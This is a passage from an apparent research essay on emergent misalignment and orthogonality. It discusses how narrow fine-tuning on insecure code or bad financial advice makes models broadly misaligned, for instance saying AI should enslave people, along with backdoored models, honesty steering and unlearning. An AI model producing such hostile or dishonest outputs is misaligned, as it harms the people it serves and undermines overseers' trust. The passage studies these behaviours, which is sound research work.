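
The pattern from the original model still worked in the misaligned model, which suggests that the misaligned model kept roughly the same internal representation of honesty but used it less. This is a little like EVR, who could still reason about the right thing to do. The steered models became more honest than the original but still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, so misalignment involves more than dishonesty.

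Emergent misalignment is also evidence against treating a model's tendencies as independent, since training a model to write bad code can change its opinions about people. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the change is broad but affects some questions much more than others, and that the model's activations before the narrow training could help predict which ones. The training shifted activations in similar ways for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. The researchers also tried other training schedules, but found no strong runs in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

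But the link can be broken. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* mentions work on narrow training that avoids broad misalignment by penalising the model for straying too far from its earlier answers. It also mentions a connection between misalignment and unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular knowledge from a model. If removing knowledge can also alter conduct, it may be harder to change a model's ability without affecting its motives than to change its motives without affecting its ability.

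It is still unclear whether any of this involves goals. A model that writes that AI should enslave people might be imitating a villain from fiction in its training data, and might do nothing to make it happen. These experiments mostly measure what models say, so they are better evidence of how models behave than of what they would pursue over a long project.

### Different goals, any goal and equally likely goals

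"Orthogonality" can mean that two minds of equal ability can have different goals, that any goal can go with any level of ability, or that every goal is equally likely to arise. The evidence from brains and models bears very differently on each claim.

Good evidence supports the claim that goals can differ when ability is the same. Drugs can give people new urges without making them stupid, intelligent people differ greatly in how much they care about others, and a backdoored model's behaviour can change while its knowledge stays the same. No person or model in these studies was far beyond human ability in all areas, so the results don't rule out that motives would converge at some much higher level. But they show that no such convergence is visible among people, and that knowing what is right doesn't reliably lead to doing it.

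Examples can't settle whether *any* goal is possible, because there are infinitely many goals. Sarma and Hay (2016) say in *Mammalian Value Systems* that orthogonality is "not a free orthogonality", since a goal affects which abilities an agent needs. For example, a program that picks out a family's most memorable photographs needs computer vision but not algebra. This restriction is mild, because the program could also be able to do algebra.

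A more serious objection is that a mind that wanted only to count grains of sand from the start might lack the curiosity to learn enough to become dangerous. But developers can train a system on everything first and change its behaviour later, so a capable mind could still have a goal that would have kept it from becoming capable. The claim that a capable mind could have any goal still depends mainly on the philosophical arguments, though these experiments make it somewhat more plausible.

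The evidence counts clearly against the claim that every goal is equally likely. People on dopamine agonists are prone to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating and sex, not to a random set of goals. Models that learn to write insecure code become hostile in ways familiar from human stories, and their earlier activations give some clue to where the hostility will appear. A system's likely goals depend heavily on what it was like before and on how people trained it.

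This makes the goals of future systems more predictable than if they were drawn at random, but not necessarily safer. After training on only bad financial advice, the Llama model gave misaligned answers to about two in five questions.
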